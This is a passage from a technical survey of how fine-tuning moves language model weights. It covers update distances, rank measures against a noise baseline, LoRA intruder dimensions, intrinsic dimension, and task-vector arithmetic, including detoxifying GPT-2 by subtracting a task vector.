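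The relative changes are harder to reconcile. *Rank Measures* reports 89% for Coder-0.5B, 92% for Coder-1.5B and 156% for Math-1.5B, whereas Wang reports 36% for Coder-1.5B and 47% for Math-1.5B. Correcting for the small tensors raises Wang's figures only to 61% and 80%. Wang's 47% (0.469) is also slightly too low for an average cosine of 0.526, which requires an average relative change of at least 0.474. This is because a tensor with a cosine of c to its starting value, for c between 0 and 1, must have a relative change of at least √(1 − c²), which is never less than 1 − c.

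Wang probably used a different ratio here. The figures in Wang's reordering experiments match one that divides the difference by the sum of the two norms, which roughly halves the result. That would make the other paper's Math-1.5B figure about 0.38, reasonably near Wang's 0.469. For Coder-7B, Wang's table gives 0.831 but the text gives a range of 0.30 to 0.47 for all four models, so neither is safe to quote.

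Two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms would be √2 times that norm, or 141%, apart. Math-1.5B is further than that from its base, partly because its weights also grew. But its cosine of 0.20 with the base, over more than a billion parameters, is thousands of times what chance would give, so the two models are still clearly related. *Rank Measures* found a cosine of 0.00 between the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B and the main published base model. It found the likely parent on a separate branch instead, with a cosine of 0.995.

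### What sets the distance

Most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a parameter moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether its gradients are large or small.

With a learning rate of 0.000001, 1,000 steps can move a weight by at most about 0.001, if every step goes the same way. If the signs are random, the steps mostly cancel and the typical total is √1,000 × 0.000001, or about 0.00003. A typical weight in a large model is around 0.02, so the two totals are changes of about 5% and 0.16%. 16-bit storage would round away the smaller change in many weights, and 52% of the entries in OLMo's RL update are exactly zero.

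In *Rank Measures*, a supervised run on Qwen2.5-0.5B took 1,840 steps with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002 and then decayed. Over that schedule, the steps would move each weight by about 0.018 if they all went in the same direction, or about 0.00052 if their signs were random. The measured displacement had a length of 10.4 across 358 million weights. That is a root-mean-square change of 10.4/√358,000,000 = 0.00055 per weight, close to the estimate for random signs.

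The same rule predicts how other runs on this model compare:

- Training on code for 1,820 steps instead of 680 should multiply the distance by √(1,820/680) = 1.64 if signs are random, and by 2.68 if all steps agree. The distance went from 6.3 to 10.1, a factor of 1.60.
- Preference training used a quarter of the learning rate and 570 steps. Scaling from the supervised run predicts a length of 1.45, and the measured length was 1.37.

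SmolLM2-360M fits the random-sign estimate less well. With the same settings, its weights moved by about 0.00084, 1.6 times the estimate, so the steps must have had the same sign more often. The data also had some effect on how far this model moved. Text with its words shuffled moved it 20.8, and ordinary Wikipedia text moved it 17.4 in almost the same number of steps.

A model whose movement has a length close to the random-sign value may still have learned. Suppose each step has a random part of size 1 and a consistent part of size f. After N steps, the random parts add up to about √N and the consistent parts to fN. With 1,840 steps, these are equal when f is 1/√1,840, or about 2.3%. A consistent part too small to notice in any one step can therefore move a weight as far as the random parts do over the whole run.

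### Where the change lands

If every weight moves by about the same amount, the larger matrices account for most of the squared change because they have more entries. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP matrices hold 88% of the weights in a block's matrices, so they should account for about 88% of the squared change, and the attention matrices for about 12%.

Wang's data suggest that this is roughly right for relative change too. In Llama-3.2-1B, the tensor that moved furthest in each block averaged 18.2%, against 12.2% for all nine tensors in the block. If the norm weights did not move, the other seven tensors, all attention or MLP matrices, averaged 15.7%, so it is unlikely that either kind moved much further than the other. This is an inference from averages, and a direct comparison of the two kinds of matrix would be better evidence.

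A developer can also set different learning rates for different parts of a model. *Altair-Nidhogg* fine-tuned a 421-million-parameter model that picks answers to multiple-choice questions. Its output layers hold 26.5 million parameters and were trained at four times the learning rate of the rest, so each of their weights should contribute 16 times as much squared change. These layers should therefore account for 52% of the squared change, and they accounted for 49% to 52% of the extra change when specialist versions were trained.

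The models show no common pattern across layers. Mistral and Qwen2.5 each moved by similar amounts in every block, while Llama-3.2-1B moved most in its first and last blocks. For Gemma-2-2B, Wang's relative changes are largest in the middle blocks and smallest in the late ones, but the cosines indicate more movement with depth, so it is unclear where Gemma changed.

Wang also tested whether the Gemma blocks with larger gradients, relative to their weights, moved further, and found a correlation of −0.12. This is weak evidence because of the conflict in the Gemma data, but it is the result expected if an Adam-like optimizer had removed the differences in gradient size.

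The parts of a model that change most in fine-tuning are not necessarily the parts that hold the new ability. *Altair-Nidhogg* transplanted parts of four specialist models into an ordinary fine-tune. The output layers accounted for half the squared change, but transplanting only them transferred none of the four skills. Transplanting only the first 14 of the 28 encoder layers transferred the whole gain on sorting personnel requests and nearly all of the gain on long, padded texts.

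In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method at a finer scale. They copied individual attention heads and MLP neurons from an instruction-following model into its base, and checked whether the base model's activations moved towards those of the tuned model. The components they identified as likely sources of the instruction-following ability were in the shallow layers.

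### How much of the route do two runs share?

Published distances are enough for a rough answer, because two displacements and the gap between their end points form a triangle. If the displacements have lengths a and b and the end points are d apart, the law of cosines gives

cos = (a² + b² − d²) / (2ab)

With a = b = 6.34 and d = 6.67, this gives the earlier estimate of 0.45 for the first two fine-tunes in *Altair-Nidhogg*, which differ only in their random seed. The estimate would be 0.42 if the second run moved 5% less than the first, and 0.47 if it moved 5% more. The paper's direct measurement, averaged over pairs of seeds, is 0.42.

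Suppose each displacement is the sum of a part that all runs share and a perpendicular part specific to the run. If the displacements have equal length, the cosine between two of them is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. About 42% of the squared length would then recur in another run.

Most of the shared part has little to do with the particular recipe, since runs with different recipes had an average cosine of 0.41. To isolate one recipe's contribution, the paper subtracted an ordinary fine-tune from a specialist with the same seed number, then compared the differences across seeds. The cosine was 0.04 for a specialist trained on rewritten option names and 0.02 for a control that mixed two recipes, so only a few percent of the squared length of that difference was specific to the recipe. Yet the specialist scored 82% on questions with swapped option names, compared with about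 33% for the ordinary fine-tune.

### Does a longer move mean a bigger gain?

Across the eight pairs in Wang's data, relative change correlated at 0.819 with the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Mistral and the two larger Qwen2.5 models changed very little and gained nothing or lost slightly, while Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama-3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points.

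Eight points are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.27 to 0.97. They aren't independent, because three are Qwen2.5 models and three are recent Llamas. The models also differ in size, data and training method, all of which could affect both distance and gain. Wang warns against reading much into the result for similar reasons.

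Controlled comparisons suggest that the distance a model moves does not by itself determine how its performance changes. *Rank Measures* added random numbers to the weights of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled so that each matrix moved as far as it had in the real post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The model produced by the real update scored 64.5% in its own chat format.

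The paper's preference training shows the same thing without damaging the model. One run trained on real preferences, and another trained on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. Both moved 1.37. On new pairs, the first model favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. By contrast, the *Altair-Nidhogg* fine-tune moved only 0.44% but raised accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%.

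Distance in output space does not predict gains any better. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and tracked each one's KL divergence from its starting model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest KL. In the runs that sampled 16 answers per question, it gained the most on OpenMath2, a separate set of math problems (7.7 points, against 2.4 and 3.6 for the other two), but the least on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K (3.0 points, against 5.2 and 11.2).

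## How many directions does an update use?

Two updates can have the same Frobenius norm even if one is confined to a single singular direction and the other is spread over a thousand. Researchers have often described fine-tuning as a change along only a few directions. This idea comes from experiments that tested how few directions are enough to learn a task, not how many ordinary training uses.

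### Training in a small random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks that could move only within a randomly chosen subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of D starting parameters, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. For a network with 199,210 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750.

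Their toy problem shows why so few directions can be enough. It has 1,000 parameters and ten conditions. The first hundred parameters must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, the parameters can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition, so the solutions form a 990-dimensional set and the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability 1.

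In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used the same method with a pretrained model as θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed about 200 trainable numbers to recognize paraphrases and about 800 to recognize duplicate questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed about 1,600 and 8,000 for the same tasks. The 90% standard is lenient, though. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, a model that gets 76.5% right meets the standard while making more than one and a half times as many errors.

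These experiments show where solutions lie, but not where ordinary training goes. Almost any straight line through a room crosses the plane of the floor if extended far enough, so one dimension is enough to reach the floor, but a falling leaf gets there without following a straight line. Similarly, training in the toy problem could drift along any of the 990 free directions and still end at a perfect solution.

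Dimension is also different from rank. If we fold a single random direction into a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, we get a random matrix of rank 1,000, so training with d = 1 would give a full-rank update. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning and proposes, explicitly as a hypothesis, that the updates also have a low "intrinsic rank". LoRA's success showed that low-rank updates can be enough. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two sufficed for matrices whose full rank is 12,288.

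LoRA can succeed even where the updates from full fine-tuning are far from low-rank. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned satellite-image models across 15 pairings of a model with a dataset. Full fine-tuning produced updates with an average effective rank (defined below) of 60% of the maximum in attention layers and 71% in MLP layers. LoRA still scored almost the same on average, 44.2 against 44.5 for full fine-tuning, on a measure of how well the predicted regions of an image overlap the true ones.

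### Five measures of rank

The strict rank of an update is not very informative, because rounding and random variation leave almost no singular value at exactly zero. Researchers therefore use measures that account for the size of each singular value. If the singular values are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, the energy of direction i is σᵢ², and its share of the total is pᵢ.

Consider an update with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, so that its total energy is 100 + 99 = 199:

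| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values at least 1% as large as σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest number of directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁, which equals ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂² | 2.0 |

The energy rank is 81, because the strongest direction provides 100 of the total of 199 and it takes 80 more directions to pass 90% of that total, or 179.1. The participation ratio is 199²/(100² + 99), and the stable rank is 199/100. If all 100 singular values were equal, the energy rank would be 90 and the other four measures would be 100.

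The measures disagree because they weight the strongest direction differently. The update has 100 directions, and one of them holds half the energy, so "nearly full rank" and "highly concentrated" are both fair descriptions. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff, and raising it from 1% to 11% of σ₁ would reduce the count from 100 to 1.

### Updates compared with noise

A rank measure, like a cosine, should be compared with its chance level. A random n × n matrix whose entries have variance 1 has a squared Frobenius norm of about n² and a largest singular value of about 2√n, so its stable rank is about n²/(4n) = n/4. For a 100 × 100 matrix, that is about 25, far above the 2.0 in the example.

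*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, by the independent researcher Muhammad Usman Altaf, makes this comparison for all five measures. Altaf fine-tuned every attention and MLP matrix in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. The optimizer settings were the same throughout, and so was the number of training tokens for each model. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initializations of the same model. The table gives each measure as a fraction of the maximum rank, averaged over matrices, and includes the two preference-training runs described earlier:

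| | Threshold count (Qwen) | Effective rank (Qwen) | Energy rank (Qwen) | Participation ratio (Qwen) | Stable rank (Qwen) | Stable rank (SmolLM2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
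| Real preferences | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 | |
| Half-swapped preferences | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 | |
| Starting weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.354 |

The threshold count puts the Qwen SFT update at 97% of full rank, only 2% below noise, but the update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, and most of the rest is spread over many weak directions. A single outlier does not explain the low stable rank, which is still only 0.126 without the strongest direction, compared with 0.440 for noise.

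These averages hide large differences between kinds of matrix. In Qwen's query matrices, which help determine where attention goes, the SFT update's stable rank was about one-eighth that of noise. In the value matrices, which carry the information that attention passes on, it was about half that of noise.

Comparing an update with random numbers is a weak test, because the difference between any two trained matrices is also structured. Altaf subtracted the main OLMo 2 1B base model from the supervised version that turned out not to descend from it. The stable rank of that difference was 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real update, so we can't use a rank measure to check whether we have subtracted the right starting model.

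### Does alignment training leave a recognizable shape?

Altaf's runs do not support the idea that instruction tuning leaves an unusually concentrated update, which one might expect if it only taught a model a style of answering. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code differed by less than 0.005. On SmolLM2, the differences were larger and appeared again with a second random seed, but the instruction run fell between the other two. Training on real preferences and on half-swapped ones also gave updates of nearly the same shape, although only the first run learned the preferences.

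The data has more effect on which directions an update uses than on how many it uses. Altaf measured the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the 16 strongest output directions of two updates. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and random ones have an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, while runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code overlapped with each other by 0.12 or 0.13. Preference training was again an exception, because the run on real preferences overlapped almost as much with the half-swapped run (0.27) as with a repeat of itself using a different seed (0.28).

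Training on shuffled text, which offers the least to learn, produced the most concentrated updates. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly pushed the model towards common words. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the main direction of the shuffled-text update had a correlation of 0.33 with word frequency, compared with 0.25 for the SFT update and 0.19 for the code update. Learning word frequencies may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't clearly distinguish the shuffled run from the other two.

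The same broad pattern appeared in 13 released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their threshold counts were 91% to 99% of the maximum, and their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. Rounding affects some of these figures. In OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the preference-training update and 3% of those in the RL update were stronger than rounding to bf16 alone could produce. Altaf's own first runs also stored their weights in bf16, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. The runs in the table used 32-bit weights.

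Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training barely changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf also examined this claim. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed the effective rank by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5%, even though such updates ruined the model's GSM8K accuracy. A small change in the effective rank of the full weights therefore doesn't show that an update is superficial.

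Some of the weak directions matter for accuracy. When Altaf removed the weakest 17% of directions, which held 1.1% of the energy, from Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update, accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems didn't measurably change. Removing a much larger set of weak directions, which held 59% of the energy, lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%. It is unclear how much of the new ability the remaining directions carried, because the base model already scored 59.5% on the full test when its prompt included worked examples.

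Altaf's controls are unusually careful, but this is one author's work, and both of the models he trained have at most half a billion parameters. He used only one of them for the preference runs. The finding about concentration also holds in larger released models, but those models can't test the comparison between kinds of data, because their developers varied many things at once.

### The new directions that LoRA adds

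The measures above describe only the update. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) checked whether the strongest singular directions of the trained weights were already present in the starting model. They compared each of the ten strongest directions in a trained matrix with every singular direction of the starting matrix, using cosine similarity. If the highest cosine was below a chosen threshold, they called the direction an "intruder dimension".

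A new direction can be nearly perpendicular to each of the old ones even though the old ones together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, an equal combination of all 4,096 perpendicular old directions has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each.

LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. The comparison used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code and mathematics. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256, but not in the model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

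A rough calculation shows why rank matters. An update with a Frobenius norm of 10 has singular values of 10/√16 = 2.5 if it is spread evenly over 16 directions, and 0.25 if it is spread evenly over 1,600. If the tenth-largest singular value of the starting matrix is 2, only the 16-direction update can put new directions among the top ten.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that models with more intruders tended to forget more. They trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA at several learning rates and measured forgetting by the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and this loss was 0.971. For LLaMA2-7B, where they measured forgetting by scores on unrelated tasks, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either model. These correlations don't show that intruders cause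 forgetting or the reverse, because a higher learning rate or longer training could increase both.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics with rank 256, multiplying its singular value by 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

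This is good evidence that the intruders were doing damage, but weaker evidence that they are especially harmful for their size. An intruder consists mostly of what training added, so weakening it also moves the weights back towards the starting model, whereas weakening an old direction moves them further away. A fairer control would be to shrink the rest of the update by the same distance.

Models trained with LoRA still forgot less than fully fine-tuned models in most of the single-task comparisons, including those where both learned the new task equally well. They forgot more at high learning rates, which produced many intruder dimensions. LoRA also did worse when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with each update merged into the weights before the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the models trained with the lowest ranks lost their earlier abilities fastest.

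Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) later reported something close to the opposite for full fine-tuning in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*. When they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions, its strongest singular directions became nearly perpendicular to the original ones, while the weaker ones hardly changed. They use this finding to motivate their own variant of LoRA.

Si and colleagues compared the first new direction with the first old one, the second with the second, and so on. If two directions have singular values of 5.0 and 4.9, a slight change can swap their order, and both cosines fall to zero although both directions survive. Shuttleworth and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for the best match. But swaps should be at least as common among the weaker directions, whose singular values usually lie closer together, and Si and colleagues found high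 agreement there. Swapping is therefore unlikely to explain the whole conflict between the two papers.

How far the models moved may also matter. Turkoglu and colleagues' overlap measure ignores order within the 32 strongest directions. With full fine-tuning, the model TerraMind moved about 19% on one dataset and kept an overlap of about 0.9. CROMA, another model, moved more than 90% on a crop-mapping dataset, and its overlap fell to between 0.24 and 0.28. Full fine-tuning can therefore replace a model's strongest directions if it moves the model far enough.

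### When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

In the original tests by Hu and colleagues, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks. RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, although the full fine-tuning score came from earlier publications. In work reviewed by Shuttleworth and colleagues, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on classification, instruction following and chat, but worse on code generation and long-form writing.

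One possible reason is that harder tasks need more directions. As Altaf recounts, Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that full fine-tuning updates needed 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to capture 90% of their energy. Task difficulty can't be the full explanation, because the energy rank describes only the update that full fine-tuning produced, and a different low-rank update might perform equally well.

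An average can hide large differences between the satellite models' results. On crop mapping, CROMA scored 37.2 with full fine-tuning and 31.6 with LoRA. On a land-cover dataset, DOFA scored 39.7 with full fine-tuning and 45.5 with LoRA. LoRA can therefore outperform full fine-tuning, perhaps because restricting the update sometimes prevents overfitting.

The type of training can matter as well as the task. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) restricted LoRA further by freezing the matrix A and training only a small selection of the entries in B. For supervised training on instructions, a random selection worked nearly as well as ordinary LoRA. With 50,000 random entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 53.0% to 61.6% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 62.4% for ordinary LoRA. The larger models gained too little from instruction training for a strong test.

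Under RL, by contrast, training 10,000 random entries raised the same base model's GSM8K accuracy only from 9.5% to 9.8%. Training 10,000 entries whose gradients consistently had the same sign raised it to 64.2%, slightly above ordinary LoRA's 62.8%. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference between RL and supervised training to how closely gradients align across successive training steps. The average cosine between gradients was 0.76 in supervised training on mathematics and 0.04 in RL, so changes to most entries in the RL run cancelled out.

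These results compare small selections with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning, and they don't show that RL always needs many parameters. Sehanobish and Lovering cite work by Morris and colleagues in which RL succeeded with 13 trainable numbers. Those models had already been instruction-tuned, and each number controlled a random mixture of parameters rather than a single one.

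## Can updates be added, subtracted and scaled like ordinary vectors?

Displacements are easy to add because they are lists of numbers, but a model's behavior doesn't always follow the arithmetic. When two displacements come from fine-tuning the same starting model, adding both to that model often gives it both skills, and subtracting one often removes the corresponding skill. This usually works only after someone has tuned the scale, and how well it works depends mainly on which inputs each update affects.

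### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues combine task vectors and add the result, scaled by λ, to a model's weights. They test three combinations:

- Addition, τ_A + τ_B, should give a model both skills.
- Negation, −τ_A, should remove a skill.
- Analogy, τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), should help with a task D that relates to C as B relates to A.

The scaling factor λ is chosen by trying several values on held-out data. In the toy example, the model starts at (20, 10, −20), and adding both displacements moves it to (26, 10, −15) with λ = 1 or (23, 10, −17.5) with λ = 0.5.

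To test addition, they fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including car models, traffic signs, satellite photos and handwritten digits. Adding two of the task vectors to the original CLIP gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

A similar experiment with text is less convincing. It tested whether adding task vectors from 427 public checkpoints could improve T5-base, a small language model, after it was fine-tuned on four classification tasks. The best choice for each task raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for a search over 427 candidates.

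To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, researchers first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with high toxicity ratings. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. An automatic classifier rated 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
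|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10,000,000,000 |

Subtracting the vector reduced toxic outputs more than training on polite comments did, and it raised perplexity less. Training the model to be worse at predicting toxic comments also stopped the toxic outputs, but it destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The random vector had no effect, so the reduction in toxic outputs depended on the direction of the subtracted vector.

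Negation also worked on images. For the largest CLIP model tested, ViT-L/14, subtracting a task's vector cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but reduced average task accuracy only to 60.9%.

The analogy experiments used product reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp. Suppose we have reviews from both sites but only the Amazon reviews have sentiment labels. We can train one model to classify the Amazon reviews and two others simply to predict the text of each site's reviews. The vector for Yelp sentiment is then

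τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

With T5-base, the analogy raised accuracy on Yelp from the Amazon classifier's 92.3% to 93.0%. A model trained on Yelp labels reached 93.4%. Across three model sizes and both target sites, the gains from the analogy ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

Ilharco and colleagues also compared task vectors from different moments in training with the final one, and found that the direction settled early. After a few hundred steps, adding the unfinished vectors for handwritten digits and satellite photos gave about the same accuracy as adding the finished ones. This is better evidence of early settling than the cosine with the final vector, which rises quickly even in a random walk. If all steps are independent and equally long, the cosine after a fraction s of the steps is about √s, so it reaches about 0.5 a quarter of the way through.

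### The scale matters

Adding task vectors at full strength (λ = 1) can work very badly with ordinary fine-tunes, though it would be the natural choice if behavior followed the arithmetic exactly. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) added all eight image task vectors to CLIP ViT-B/32 at full strength. The result averaged 32.0% on the eight tasks, below the original model's 48.4%. The best scale raised the average to 73.5%, while models fine-tuned separately on each task averaged 92.8%. With fourteen tasks, the sum scored 15.6% at full strength and 68.9% at the best scale.

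Higher learning rates make the problem worse. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduced the accuracy of merged models faster than that of individual fine-tuned models, so a checkpoint can perform well on its own and still be hard to combine with others.

### Why adding can work at all

In the linear approximation from earlier, a small displacement δ changes a model's output by ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ. If δ = τ_A + τ_B, this change is ∇f · τ_A + ∇f · τ_B, so the effects of the two task vectors add up. But a good merged model should also behave as if it contained only τ_A when given an input from task A, which means τ_B should have no effect on that input.

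Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this condition weight disentanglement. For task vectors τ₁, …, τ_T with coefficients α₁, …, α_T, it requires

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t)

for every input x that belongs to task t, and the original output f(x; θ₀) for every input that belongs to none of the tasks.

Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and two fine-tunes have displacements τ_A = (2, 0) and τ_B = (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), τ_A raises the output by 2 and τ_B has no effect. On the input (1, 1), τ_A raises it by 2 and τ_B by 3. If task A's inputs look like (1, 1), adding τ_B spoils answers that τ_A had corrected, even though the model is exactly linear in its weights and the two displacements are perpendicular.

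If the output is instead w₁³x₁ + w₂³x₂, the model is no longer linear in its weights. But when task A's inputs are all multiples of (1, 0) and task B's are all multiples of (0, 1), the two updates never interfere, however long they are. Linearity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for task arithmetic. Staying near the starting weights helps by making the linear approximation more accurate, but that doesn't confine an update's effects to its own task either.

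The example also bears on Ilharco and colleagues' tentative suggestion that interference is limited because the vectors for most pairs of tasks are nearly perpendicular. Almost any two vectors in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, though they did find higher cosines for related tasks. In the linear approximation, τ_B must be perpendicular to the gradients ∇f at task A's inputs to avoid interfering with task A, and the angle between τ_A and τ_B doesn't determine whether it is.

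### Testing linearity and locality separately

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether task arithmetic uses only the linear part of the network by repeating it in the linear approximation of CLIP, using the displacements from ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried linearized fine-tuning, which trains the approximation itself, so the output is exactly linear in the displacement throughout training. The table shows their results for ViT-B/32. The third column is the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by that of the corresponding specialist.

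| Method | Accuracy with eight tasks added | Share of specialists' accuracy | Accuracy on a subtracted task | ImageNet accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary displacements in the linear approximation | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 60.8% |

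Applying the ordinary displacements in the linear approximation lowered the summed model's accuracy by 14 points, so ordinary task arithmetic must also use the nonlinear part of the network. But in the approximation, the summed model kept a larger share of the single-task models' accuracy, which suggests less interference between tasks. Linearized training recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and kept this advantage. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning after addition was smaller for ViT-L/14, at 88.5% against 85.1%.

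A second experiment repeated the procedure with networks that started from random weights, and it shows that linearity isn't enough to make task vectors add successfully. Linearized training gave specialists with an average accuracy of 27.8%, but adding their eight task vectors gave only 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 48.5% for the specialists to 5.5% for the combined model. The linearized networks were linear by construction, so they must have lacked locality. Pretraining seems to provide locality, although the experiment doesn't show how.

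Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure locality directly by counting how often a model with two task vectors predicts a different class from a model with only the relevant one. For pretrained CLIP, such disagreements were rare near the starting point and became more common when the coefficients scaling the vectors rose above 1. This fits the finding that coefficients below 1 usually work best.

### Can training make updates more linear, or more local?

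One way to keep a model near its linear approximation is to penalize its distance from the start, with the same penalty that Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, work out what this guarantees. With a penalty of strength μ, the distance after training time t is at most

C(1 − e^(−μt))/μ

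where C depends on the model's initial error and on how sensitive its outputs are to its weights. This never exceeds C/μ, whereas the bound without a penalty is Ct and grows for as long as training continues. They then derive a limit on how far the trained model's outputs can differ from those of a linearized version. That second limit still grows with training time, however strong the penalty is.

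They tested this with LoRA on RoBERTa-base. These are some of their results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews:

| Penalty strength | Distance from start | Output gap to the linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Only the strong penalties narrowed the gap. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 cut the distance by 79% but widened the gap by 15%. In this experiment, distance from the start was therefore a poor guide to how linear a fine-tune was. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss, while the experiments used an Adam-like optimizer and a different loss, so the evidence as a whole does not fully support the paper's title.

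Sommariva and colleagues try to get the benefits of a linearized model in an ordinary one. For each task, they train a linearized "teacher" and an ordinary "student" together. The student learns to do the task and to match the teacher's final activations, both with the two models' displacements at full size and with them scaled down by the same random factor. This encourages the student to respond to scaling as the teacher does.

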